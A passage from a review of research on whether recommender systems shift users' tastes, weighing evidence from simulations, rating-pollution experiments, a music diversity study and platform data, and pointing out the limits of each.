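Knight finds that listeners' long-run welfare first rises and then falls as a recommender's predictions get noisier. Moderate errors give listeners a break from overplayed music and a chance to come to like unfamiliar music, while large errors produce bad recommendations. In this setting, random recommendations therefore benefit listeners as well as improving the data. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, a little noise sped up the drift to extremes because the interests that took over never wore out.

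The result is theoretical, and Knight tested it only on simulated listeners, so a platform can't use it to decide how much noise would be best. Knight's main example is an algorithm in 1978 that would have recommended hip-hop to disco and funk listeners, recorded low engagement and stopped promoting it. That is possible, but a personalized recommender might instead have found the people who already loved hip-hop at block parties in the Bronx.

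### Evidence that tastes change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes comparing users' preferences with those they would have developed without the recommender, which is the comparison the cooking example needs. It applies the idea to simulated users and notes that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. The closest experiments mostly measure something other than a lasting change in taste.

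Recommendations most clearly affect the ratings people give. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments, two with television programmes and one with jokes, in which people's ratings moved towards the rating a recommender displayed. The effect was proportional to how far the researchers had shifted the displayed rating, and it depended on how reliable the recommender seemed. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) call this preference pollution in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*. They note that ratings can serve as ground truth only if they cover a representative set of items and don't depend on the system's predictions. Showing items at random makes the coverage representative, but the ratings remain polluted if users still see the predictions.

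Pollution can make a prediction look more accurate without any change in taste. Suppose people shift their ratings a third of the way towards the prediction they see. Someone who would have given a programme three stars sees a prediction of five and gives it 3.7, so the prediction's error shrinks from 2 stars to 1.3. The experiments are strong evidence that displayed predictions distort ratings. But the television viewers gave their ratings right after watching, so the experiments don't show whether they would want more programmes of the same kind a month later.

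Recommendations also change what people expect. In a field experiment on films, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) found that recommending a film changed people's beliefs about it, and that these beliefs guided their choices. There were signs that people also drew conclusions about similar films. A viewer who starts watching westerns after a few recommendations may have learned that westerns suit them, but in a log this looks the same as a new taste. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes an experiment in which simple changes to the ranking of posts also affected participants' beliefs about facts.

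Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) made the most direct attempt to follow attitudes over time in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*. They recruited 110 people in southern Europe who didn't particularly know or like electronic music, and randomly assigned them to more or less diverse mixes of it. After four weeks of observation, participants listened to a mix every weekday for four weeks, then had four weeks without any. The researchers questioned them before, during and after the listening period.

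Porcaro and colleagues report that diverse recommendations made people more open to electronic music and more curious about it, and that listening weakened both positive and negative preconceptions. The study followed people for a month after the last mix, which is a strength. But both groups heard electronic music, so the random assignment tests the effect of diversity rather than of exposure. A change in both groups could also come from answering the same questionnaire every week, or from paid participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

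Behaviour on real platforms is harder to interpret, because the recommender may have changed rather than the user. Luo and colleagues favour that explanation for the lasting effects of the bedtime campaign on the Chinese video app. They argue that users acting out of habit would have repeated their existing viewing patterns, whereas the mix of content changed across 38 categories. The campaign hardly changed the share of celebrity videos recommended to the fifth of users who already got the most of them (−0.05%). It raised that share by 1.13% and 1.71% in the next two fifths, and by 0.62% among the rest. Luo and colleagues see this as a sign that the system learned most about users with moderate exposure. But the pattern could equally have arisen because those users had the most room to develop a taste for celebrity videos, so it doesn't show whether the recommender or the users changed.

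*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which all users got book recommendations from both their preferred genres and others. Some users also got nudges, such as a note that a book was popular. The nudges had a residual effect on users' profiles, which the survey presents as a sign of possible long-term benefits. However, a profile usually summarizes what someone has chosen, so it can change without a change in taste. In the Spotify podcast trial, by contrast, the effects faded soon after the personalized recommendations stopped.

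*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 using Barrier-to-Exit, a measure of how hard it is for users to change their preferences. Barrier-to-Exit rose significantly over that period. But the analysis covers only users whose preferences did change by this measure, and it has no comparison group without recommendations. A growing catalogue or a change in who rates books could also have contributed to the rise.
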